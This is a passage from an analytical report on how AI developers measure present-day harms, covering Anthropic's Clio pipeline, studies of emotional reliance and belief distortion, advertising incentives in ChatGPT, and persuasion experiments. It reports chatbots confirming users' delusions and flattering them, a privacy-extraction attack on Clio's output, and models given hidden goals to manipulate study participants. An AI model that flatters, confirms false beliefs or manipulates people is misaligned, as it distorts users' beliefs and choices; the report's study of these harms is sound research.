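5. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
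6. A final check removes any description that could identify a person or a small organization.

Suppose 300 people ask Claude whether their neighbours are spying on them. An analyst would see a group of conversations with a title about suspected surveillance, and the size of the group, without reading any of the conversations. The group would appear even if nobody had thought to look for surveillance beforehand.

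Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a million would have cost about $490 at 2024 prices. Interpreting the results takes expensive staff time, but computing costs hardly justify a developer's leaving a common harm unstudied.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on ordinary subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 categories. On a second set, about the subjects that matter most for safety, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid discussing such material and partly to overlapping categories.

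People also compared 200 summaries with the real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. This makes it harder to study emotional reliance or delusions, which often develop over long conversations. Clio can also miss sarcasm, invent details or group unlike conversations together, and because it discards small groups, it misses patterns shared by only a handful of people. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio can't prove a harm is absent.

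When Anthropic's safety staff look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorized employees can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy rules therefore limit what Anthropic can publish much more than what it can find out.

In a test, about 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained identifying information, but none of Clio's final descriptions did. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, challenges the claim that the output is safe. If such attacks work in practice, Anthropic may have to publish less detail or discard larger groups of conversations, which would make rare harms even harder to see.

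### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts. The researchers removed writing tasks, such as stories and blog posts, and kept the 131,484 conversations (2.9%) in which people had an emotional or psychological need. These included requests for coaching, counselling or advice about relationships, as well as companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

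Leaving out stories makes sense in a study of companionship, but the study can then miss harm to a suicidal user who asks for help with a story about their own death.

The 2.9% is also a share of conversations, not of people. If every user had ten conversations, the share of users with at least one emotional conversation would be about a quarter if those conversations were spread at random, but about 3% if some users had only emotional conversations and the rest had none. Anthropic did not analyse the data by user, and it says this made emotional dependence difficult to study.

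The researchers also tested whether people's moods seemed to get worse. They scored the language of each user's first three and last three messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and found that people usually ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring", but noted that people tend to describe their problem at the start, which would produce some improvement anyway. Flattery could also raise the score, because if Claude tells a man that he really is a prophet, he will probably sound happier. The measure can therefore detect deepening despair, but it can't distinguish comfort from encouragement of a delusion.

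Similarly, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. Perhaps most people asked for reasonable things, or perhaps Claude agreed too easily.

Anthropic's study measured how common emotional use was in 2025, but the company said it had not examined delusions, extreme use or dependence. It left these harms, the ones that most worry critics, for later.

### False beliefs and borrowed decisions

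Seven months later, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined delusions and other ways a chatbot might mislead someone. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the study would count as half a paper for the company under Strauss and colleagues' method.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person "disempowered" in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a conversation, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

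The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
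|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user consistently leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different parts of life, to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Neither column of percentages measures harm directly. A person who relies on Claude for every decision may get good advice, and Sharma and colleagues say that an ordinary visit to a doctor has the same kind of potential. The last column depends on what users revealed in the same conversation, such as regret over sending a message Claude wrote. It leaves out users who never returned to complain or never realized that a belief was false.

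In the typical conversation about a false belief, the user asked Claude to confirm the belief, Claude did, and the user built on it. Claude rarely made up the false claim itself. In the conversations about actions, users often asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative. In about 50 cases, users sent such messages and then regretted it, often because the words did not feel like their own.

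The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health. A chatbot that behaved like Claude but attracted fewer programmers would have a higher overall rate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but this assumes that other chatbots have the same rate as Claude.

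More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it unless the human had chosen "severe". One classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority, including some who called it their master, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master. Such conversations were the second-largest group among the 539 that the researchers examined for this trait. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

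### The trend and the thumbs-up

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look back over a year, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, the month Anthropic published its reassuring results on emotional use.

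The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain it. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month and 40 of them have this potential. If better models halve the other 960, because fewer people complain about ordinary mistakes, the share rises from 4% to 7.7% even though the number with this potential is still 40. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects.

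Anthropic could answer much of this question by running the same classifiers on a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and saving only the totals. It would not have to keep anyone's conversations longer.

In the same data, users gave a higher-than-average share of thumbs-ups to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Ratings were also above average where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Users' approval is a particularly poor guard against delusion because people who accept a false belief don't know it is false, whereas they can regret an action such as messaging an ex-partner. OpenAI's experience with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o also suggests that approval is a poor guard. But the ratings cover whole conversations, so they can't show whether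 the same users would have preferred a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They used Claude to create 360 prompts likely to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose among these replies. Its choices contained roughly the same share of disempowering replies as the full set, so it neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it. This alignment research grew directly out of evidence from a product already in use.

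### OpenAI's map of what people do with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also used automated classifiers to study consumer conversations. Nearly 80% of them were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, while programming and self-expression each made up a small share. The paper covers ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. It concludes that ChatGPT creates economic value by helping people make decisions. The abstract gives no rate for bad advice, dependence or any other harm.

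OpenAI's economists wrote the study with David Deming of Harvard. In its announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI says the growth in use supports its belief that access to AI should be treated as a basic right.

A breakdown of use by topic can help people who study harm decide where to look. If practical guidance is one of the main uses, for example, its quality affects a great many people. But a topic label can hide a harm. A conversation with a man who believes he has overturned modern physics may be labeled "seeking information", and a woman's request for a message to end her marriage may be labeled "writing". The small share classified as self-expression therefore does not show that few people have an emotional stake in what ChatGPT tells them.

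Sharma and colleagues and the OpenAI team each had 1.5 million conversations to study. The studies differ mainly because OpenAI asked what people used ChatGPT for, while Anthropic asked about distortion. OpenAI did study emotional harm elsewhere, in its trial with MIT and its October 2025 estimates, so its study of purposes is poor evidence of neglect on its own. Still, OpenAI could combine the two approaches by reporting, for each purpose, how often ChatGPT confirmed a false belief or gave dangerous advice.

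### Business customers

Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio leaves out businesses that use Claude through the API. They are right about the published results, which exclude all business customers. The later studies of emotional use and distortion also cover only consumer conversations.

But Tamkin and colleagues disclose in their footnotes that Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations and restricts the results to authorized staff. Critics could more fairly object that Anthropic doesn't publish what it finds in that traffic. Clio excludes customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

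The gap matters most for companion apps. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and found it in less than 0.1% of conversations in its own app. The company warns that products built for roleplay or therapy may show very different patterns. Businesses can fairly expect confidentiality, but a single rate combining thousands of customers would not expose any of them.

### What conversations can't show

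Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband, and Claude tells her that he is abusive and she should go. The conversation may not show whether he is abusive or whether she left, and it can't show whether she was glad a year later. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomized trials and research that follows people across several conversations. OpenAI and MIT had already run such a trial, but it lasted only a month.

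Anthropic's results also depend on Claude's ratings of its own conversations. If training has taught Claude that warm agreement is good support, it may fail to recognise when that agreement is a fault. Comparing its ratings with people's helps, and Sharma and colleagues published their instructions so that other developers can run the same test. Independently checking the reported rates would still require access to Anthropic's conversations.

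Outsiders have some data of their own. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's, researchers recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories. Software on each person's device removed names and contact details before the upload. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses donated ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health.

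With complete histories, researchers can follow a person from one conversation to the next, and could ask donors what happened afterward. But volunteers may not be typical users, and measuring rare harms requires very large samples. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of beliefs, 10,000 donated conversations would contain about eight cases, too few to measure the rate reliably.

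Developers can also protect privacy while studying conversations over more than a single week. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which Microsoft Research's ethics reviewers approved, examines conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time. Its researchers analysed only the output of classifiers and other measurements, and reported only figures based on more than 200 users.

Anthropic reported a rising trend and evidence that users like some conversations that may mislead them. This is some evidence that it doesn't release only flattering results, although outsiders can't know what else its staff have found with Clio. It is less clear how much the company has changed. In 2025 it said it had begun working with ThroughLine, an online crisis support specialist, and was using its own findings to guide that work. Sharma and colleagues propose training that accounts for users' long-term interests,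 and occasional check-ins in which the chatbot asks people how they are using it. If Anthropic adopts either idea, it could repeat the December measurement and publish the new rates.

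## Advertising in ChatGPT and the incentive not to study engagement

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers. Ad revenue, unlike a flat subscription fee, can rise when people use the chatbot more. This gives OpenAI a new reason to want heavy use, and critics fear it also gives the company a new incentive not to study whether heavy use harms people.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

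Sam Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. But in January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it planned to show ads to logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. It would not show ads on Plus, Pro or business accounts. OpenAI argued that ads would widen access by letting people use ChatGPT with fewer limits without paying.

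In the announcement, OpenAI also said that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or place them near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

By late August, ChatGPT ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the annual rate at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)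 cautions that the $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak.

Even $3 billion equals only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). But the same report says OpenAI was nearly 20% behind its own forecast and planned to roll out advertising more widely. OpenAI aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Off Rivals' Ads on ChatGPT*.

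### Rules that have already changed

OpenAI still makes its main promises in much the same words, but it has loosened several of its advertising rules. At launch it rejected advertisers in dating, health, financial services and politics, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. By August it accepted some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). A health company can now advertise in ChatGPT, but not beside a conversation about the user's own health.

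In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote that when several ads competed for a place, it would show the most relevant one first. By October, its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, also listed advertisers' bids as a factor. The page also mentions ads for people who haven't logged in and a test of ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image.

OpenAI said from the start that it would adjust how ads appear, so it didn't break a promise by making these changes. But they all let it sell more ads or charge more for them. The published rules are also incomplete. In September OpenAI told some partners that it would no longer take ads for image and audio tools that compete with its own. PYMNTS notes that this rule was missing from OpenAI's advertising policy.

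### Zoë Hitzig's warning

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned the day the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay, where she warned that OpenAI risked repeating Facebook's mistakes, according to Edwards's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026).

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself and accepts that models are expensive to run. But she worries about how much people have confided in ChatGPT, including medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. She warns that using this material for advertising could make it possible to manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports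 that she also doubts OpenAI will keep its promises.

OpenAI's rules keep conversations away from advertisers, but when personalization is on, OpenAI's system can use past chats and saved memories to choose an ad. If a man tells ChatGPT in March that his marriage is failing and asks in June about renting a small flat, no advertiser would learn about the marriage, but OpenAI's system could take it into account. OpenAI's list of sensitive topics does not include relationships or religion, though the list may not be complete. Users can turn personalization off.

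The loosened rules lend some support to Hitzig's distrust. But she mainly fears what advertising will lead OpenAI to do later, and the changes published so far concern who may advertise and where, not the content of ChatGPT's answers.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude and made the issue a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. NOWnews' *ChatGPT要插廣告了* reports that Altman, in response, called the campaign untrue and said Anthropic serves the rich.

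Anthropic has a commercial interest in refusing ads. It took in $11.6 billion in the June quarter, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, and it is particularly strong in coding and office tools. It therefore gives up less revenue than would a company with a billion users who mostly don't pay, and the refusal helps to sell Claude.

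Altman's retort is self-interested too, but a developer that doesn't run ads in its chatbot does have less reason to give generous usage limits to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig described the problem as how to avoid both excluding people from these tools and "potentially manipulating them as consumers".

### What one more message is worth

A simple example shows how subscription and ad revenue differ. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, and each message costs OpenAI one cent to answer, so OpenAI keeps 20 − 0.01*n* dollars if the subscriber sends *n* messages that month. A free user gets a smaller model that costs a tenth of a cent per message. One reply in four carries an ad, and each ad earns 0.8 cents. That averages 0.2 cents per message, so OpenAI keeps (0.002 − 0.001)*n* dollars from *n* messages.

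| Messages a month | Left after costs, Plus subscriber | Left after costs, free user with ads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $19.00 | $0.10 |
| 300 | $17.00 | $0.30 |
| 900 | $11.00 | $0.90 |

OpenAI loses $6 if the subscriber goes from 300 messages to 900, but gains 60 cents if the free user does the same. Across a billion users, that gain would come to $600 million a month. The costs and the ad price are invented, but the share of replies with ads is close to the 26% that the analytics firm Similarweb estimated in August, according to Asianet Newsable.

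The result depends on the price of an ad. If each ad earned less than 0.4 cents, every extra message would lose money even though revenue went up. The subject of the conversation also matters, because ads appear mostly when someone seems to want to buy something. OpenAI gains more from one extra question about hotels than from an hour-long conversation about loneliness, and under its own rules a conversation about mental health should carry no ads. Such conversations can still be profitable if they bring the user back, because the user may later ask about something to buy.

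In August OpenAI lifted its limits on text messages for free and Go accounts, the two tiers that carry ads, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). We would expect this from the example, because a free user's messages cost OpenAI money, and ads may cover that cost. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as a small model that had become cheap to run. Free users can still turn off ads, but they then get fewer messages, and ChatGPT may offer to turn the ads back on when they reach the limit.

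However, advertising does not have to lead OpenAI to pursue longer use. Its ad revenue of $3 billion a year is less than $3 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. OpenAI could raise that figure by showing more ads or charging more for them, even if people sent no more messages. Advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as a sale, so OpenAI's ad revenue depends heavily on whether people act on the ads. This makes persuasion at least as serious a concern as time spent.

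### Subscriptions reward habit too

A flat fee gives a company a reason to limit a customer's use only as long as the customer keeps paying. If a share *k* of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/*k* months, or 20 months if 5% cancel. A subscriber who sends 300 messages a month is worth $17 a month, or $340 over those 20 months.

Now suppose she comes to rely on ChatGPT, sends 900 messages a month and has only a 2% chance of cancelling each month. She stays for 50 months on average and is worth 50 × $11, or $550, which is more than before even though she costs more to serve each month. In this example, tripling her use makes OpenAI more money if it cuts her monthly chance of cancelling from 5% to below about 3.2%.

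Refusing ads, as Anthropic does, therefore removes one incentive to encourage dependence but leaves another in place. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to promote "disengagement", that is, to encourage people to rely on them less, and see no apparent economic incentive for companies to do this. That is slightly too strong, because a company that charges a flat fee saves money when a customer chats less, provided she doesn't cancel, so it could profit from discouraging very heavy use. But it has much less reason to help her discover that she doesn't need the product.

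### Daily users and time spent

OpenAI was pursuing engagement before it sold any ads. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the ChatGPT team was tracking return visits by April 2025 and later that year had a goal of increasing daily users. OpenAI may already have been planning to sell advertising, but a subscription business would have had enough reason to set such a goal.

The goal is consistent with OpenAI's later statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent, because someone who asks one question every morning adds to the number of daily users but hardly at all to time spent. OpenAI could keep its promise to the letter and still try to make ChatGPT a daily habit.

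The promise is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. It would mean more if OpenAI published the measures it uses to decide whether to release a new version, including any that count return visits.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI said in March that the ads in ChatGPT had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong. It gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust.

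These measures can show whether ads annoy people, but they would miss successful manipulation. A woman who makes a bad purchase because an ad reached her when she was vulnerable may trust ChatGPT as much as before. A low dismissal rate could mean that people like the ads, ignore them, or mistake them for part of the answer. User ratings had a similar weakness as a training signal for GPT-4o, because people also rate flattery highly.

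OpenAI collects better evidence of whether ads sway people, but it does so for advertisers. Advertisers can use its tools to track what visitors do on their websites after clicking an ad. In one example OpenAI published, an online shop made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. That figure does not show how many customers would have bought the product anyway, or how many regretted buying it. OpenAI could learn about regret by surveying a sample of buyers a month later.

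OpenAI's posts on advertising also don't report whether people who see ads use ChatGPT more or become more dependent on it. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning free users to see ads or not, keeping message limits the same for both groups, and running its existing classifiers for emotional reliance on their conversations. The classifiers would make mistakes, but the error rates should be similar in both groups.

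The experiment would need about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in heightened attachment from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% of users to 0.165%. In general, an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* in a share *p* of users requires about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people per group. Each group would be less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Few outside researchers could recruit so many people, but OpenAI could run the experiment without changing what most users see.

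Comparisons that don't use random assignment would be much weaker. People who opt out of ads on the free tier also accept lower limits, and they may already differ from other users. Comparing countries before and after ads arrived would be difficult too. OpenAI announced the launch of ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea on 11 August, the same week it lifted the limits on text messages. If people there began to use ChatGPT more, either change could be the cause.

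### Has advertising stopped any research?

OpenAI clearly has an incentive to avoid unwelcome findings about engagement, but that does not show that it cancelled or hid a study to protect its ad revenue. Neither does Hitzig's resignation or Meta's decision to abandon its research on people who stopped using Facebook.

Some evidence weighs against the idea that advertising discourages this research. OpenAI supplied anonymized patterns for Transluce's test of chatbots, which was published half a year after the first ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic, which has no ads, left dependence out of its 2025 study of emotional conversations, so a developer can evidently leave this subject unstudied for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring it.

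But OpenAI published its two most revealing studies of emotional reliance, the trial with MIT and the October 2025 estimates, before it had any advertising revenue. If it repeated the October estimates with the same method and published them, that would be good evidence that it is still willing to release such results. If it never does, advertising will be only one possible explanation, because the lawsuits that families have filed against OpenAI also give it a reason not to publish. Much stronger evidence of suppression would be an internal record of a researcher proposing to measure how ads affect reliance and a manager refusing because of the revenue at stake.

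## Research on persuasion and manipulation by AI models

ChatGPT's answers, like the ads below them, can change what people believe and do. Critics count persuasion among the present harms that developers neglect. Yet some developers list it among the severe risks of frontier models, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI used to do so but later stopped. We can therefore compare what companies do about the same harm when they class it as a frontier risk and when they don't.

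### In and out of the safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a document that lists the severe risks a developer tracks and the thresholds at which the developer must act. OpenAI's first, the Preparedness Framework, covered four risks: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each on a scale from "low" to "critical".

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would prioritize risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion failed to meet.

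Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even put persuasion on its new list of less understood risks for further research. He had considered persuasion's inclusion in the first framework a strength that other companies' frameworks lacked.

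Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. In the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google still calls this threshold exploratory. The same version introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover only weapons and misaligned models, not manipulation.

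Other companies now list manipulation too, though not always in the same kind of document. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes it among the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic covers it in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, but not among the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that sets out what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI has also put manipulation back on a list, in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* written to comply with Californian and European rules. Europe's code of practice for AI developers names manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI's framework sets capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. Although OpenAI had once graded its models on persuasion,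 it said it was "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

Listing a risk in a safety framework guarantees little, so a company's tests are better evidence of its priorities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the researchers found that phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later what to do.

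### Google DeepMind's experiments

When Google added its threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results of nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, which involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investment and health.

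Some researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation gets around people's reasoning, for example by frightening them or inventing a deadline.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they preferred one of two dietary supplements. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

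- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier supplement, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent information.
- The third read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm.

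On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition or agree to a similar step. Both also did better than the cards on several measures in the investment studies. The model did worst on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion people already held.

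A conversation may persuade people by legitimate means, so the comparison with the cards can't show that manipulation works. Comparing the two versions of the model is more informative. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the more manipulative version was no more effective at changing opinions on policy. In their main results, Akbulut and colleagues describe a clear advantage for that version on only two of 12 outcomes, one in investment and one in health.

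Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests only on Americans may therefore learn little about many of its other users. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for Google DeepMind, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies may not predict behaviour outside them.

Even so, this is the kind of research critics accuse companies of avoiding. Google DeepMind measured effects on people in finance and health, released results with Gemini 3 Pro, and then published its materials so others could repeat the tests. It did this work under a framework for severe risks, so the "frontier" label seems to have helped produce research that is also useful for understanding everyday products.

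### AI against champion debaters

Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but their own experiments suggest that this is no longer true. The team included researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it set models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI against people with strong incentives to win.

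In the first three of four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, the researchers paid them to prepare, and the best could win £1,000.

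| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

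The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues report that an earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, found that factual richness mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person.

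We usually want people to change their minds because of facts, but accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied also had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false. If 10% of an AI's claims were wrong (a hypothetical rate), someone would read nearly four false claims in a conversation containing 37 claims, and would probably feel well informed.

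The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence. The result doesn't show that Claude would raise more than the same canvassers on a doorstep, because the canvassers had to work by text rather than face to face, and people may give away a study bonus more easily than their own money.

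Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

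### Influence that nobody asked for

In both sets of experiments, the researchers gave the model a side to argue. This is a good way to study what a political campaign or a fraudster could do with it, but it is much less useful for studying influence that nobody intended. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot for a summary of the debate over whether her town should cap rents, and get four arguments against and two in favour. Nobody instructed the chatbot to persuade her, but she may form an opinion she didn't have before.

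Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that ordinary political conversations with chatbots shifted people's views. Anthropic's study of belief distortion in real conversations with Claude and the research on sycophancy also concern influence that no third party requested. Some benchmarks check a model's replies for tactics such as flattery or attempts to keep a user talking, but they don't measure how the replies affect people.

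The 8.8% figure from Google DeepMind comes closer, because nobody told the model to manipulate. But the model still had a hidden goal, which a chatbot asked for a neutral summary should not have. Akbulut and colleagues say that earlier persuasion experiments with people did not record how often models used manipulative tactics. At least in experiments with human participants, researchers seem to have studied what models can do when instructed far more than what they do unprompted.

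One reason is that unprompted influence is harder to measure. If researchers tell a model to argue for rent caps, they know which way to expect opinions to move. Without an instruction they don't, and the average change can be zero even when everyone's opinion has moved. For example, a chatbot might move half its users five points towards rent caps, perhaps by agreeing with what they already thought, and the other half five points away. Researchers could get around this by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots, having them ask the same neutral questions, and comparing the average and spread of their opinions afterwards. If one group ended up three points more favourable to rent caps, at least one of the chatbots would be influencing its users.

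Developers have particular reason to run such tests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will defend. They also note that a campaigner would struggle to get people to spend 14 minutes in a written conversation without paying them. This obstacle does not apply to ChatGPT, because its users start the conversation themselves. Even a weak slant could matter, especially if people return before the effect of the last conversation has faded.

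### Monitoring or thresholds?

In its 2026 framework, OpenAI argues that many risks from manipulation, including influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring products after release, not by testing models beforehand. The argument is strong for influence operations, because a model that can write a moving appeal for a charity can also write one for a fake charity, and a test of its writing ability won't distinguish the two uses. The signs of an operation, such as many accounts requesting posts in the names of invented people, appear only once the model is in use.

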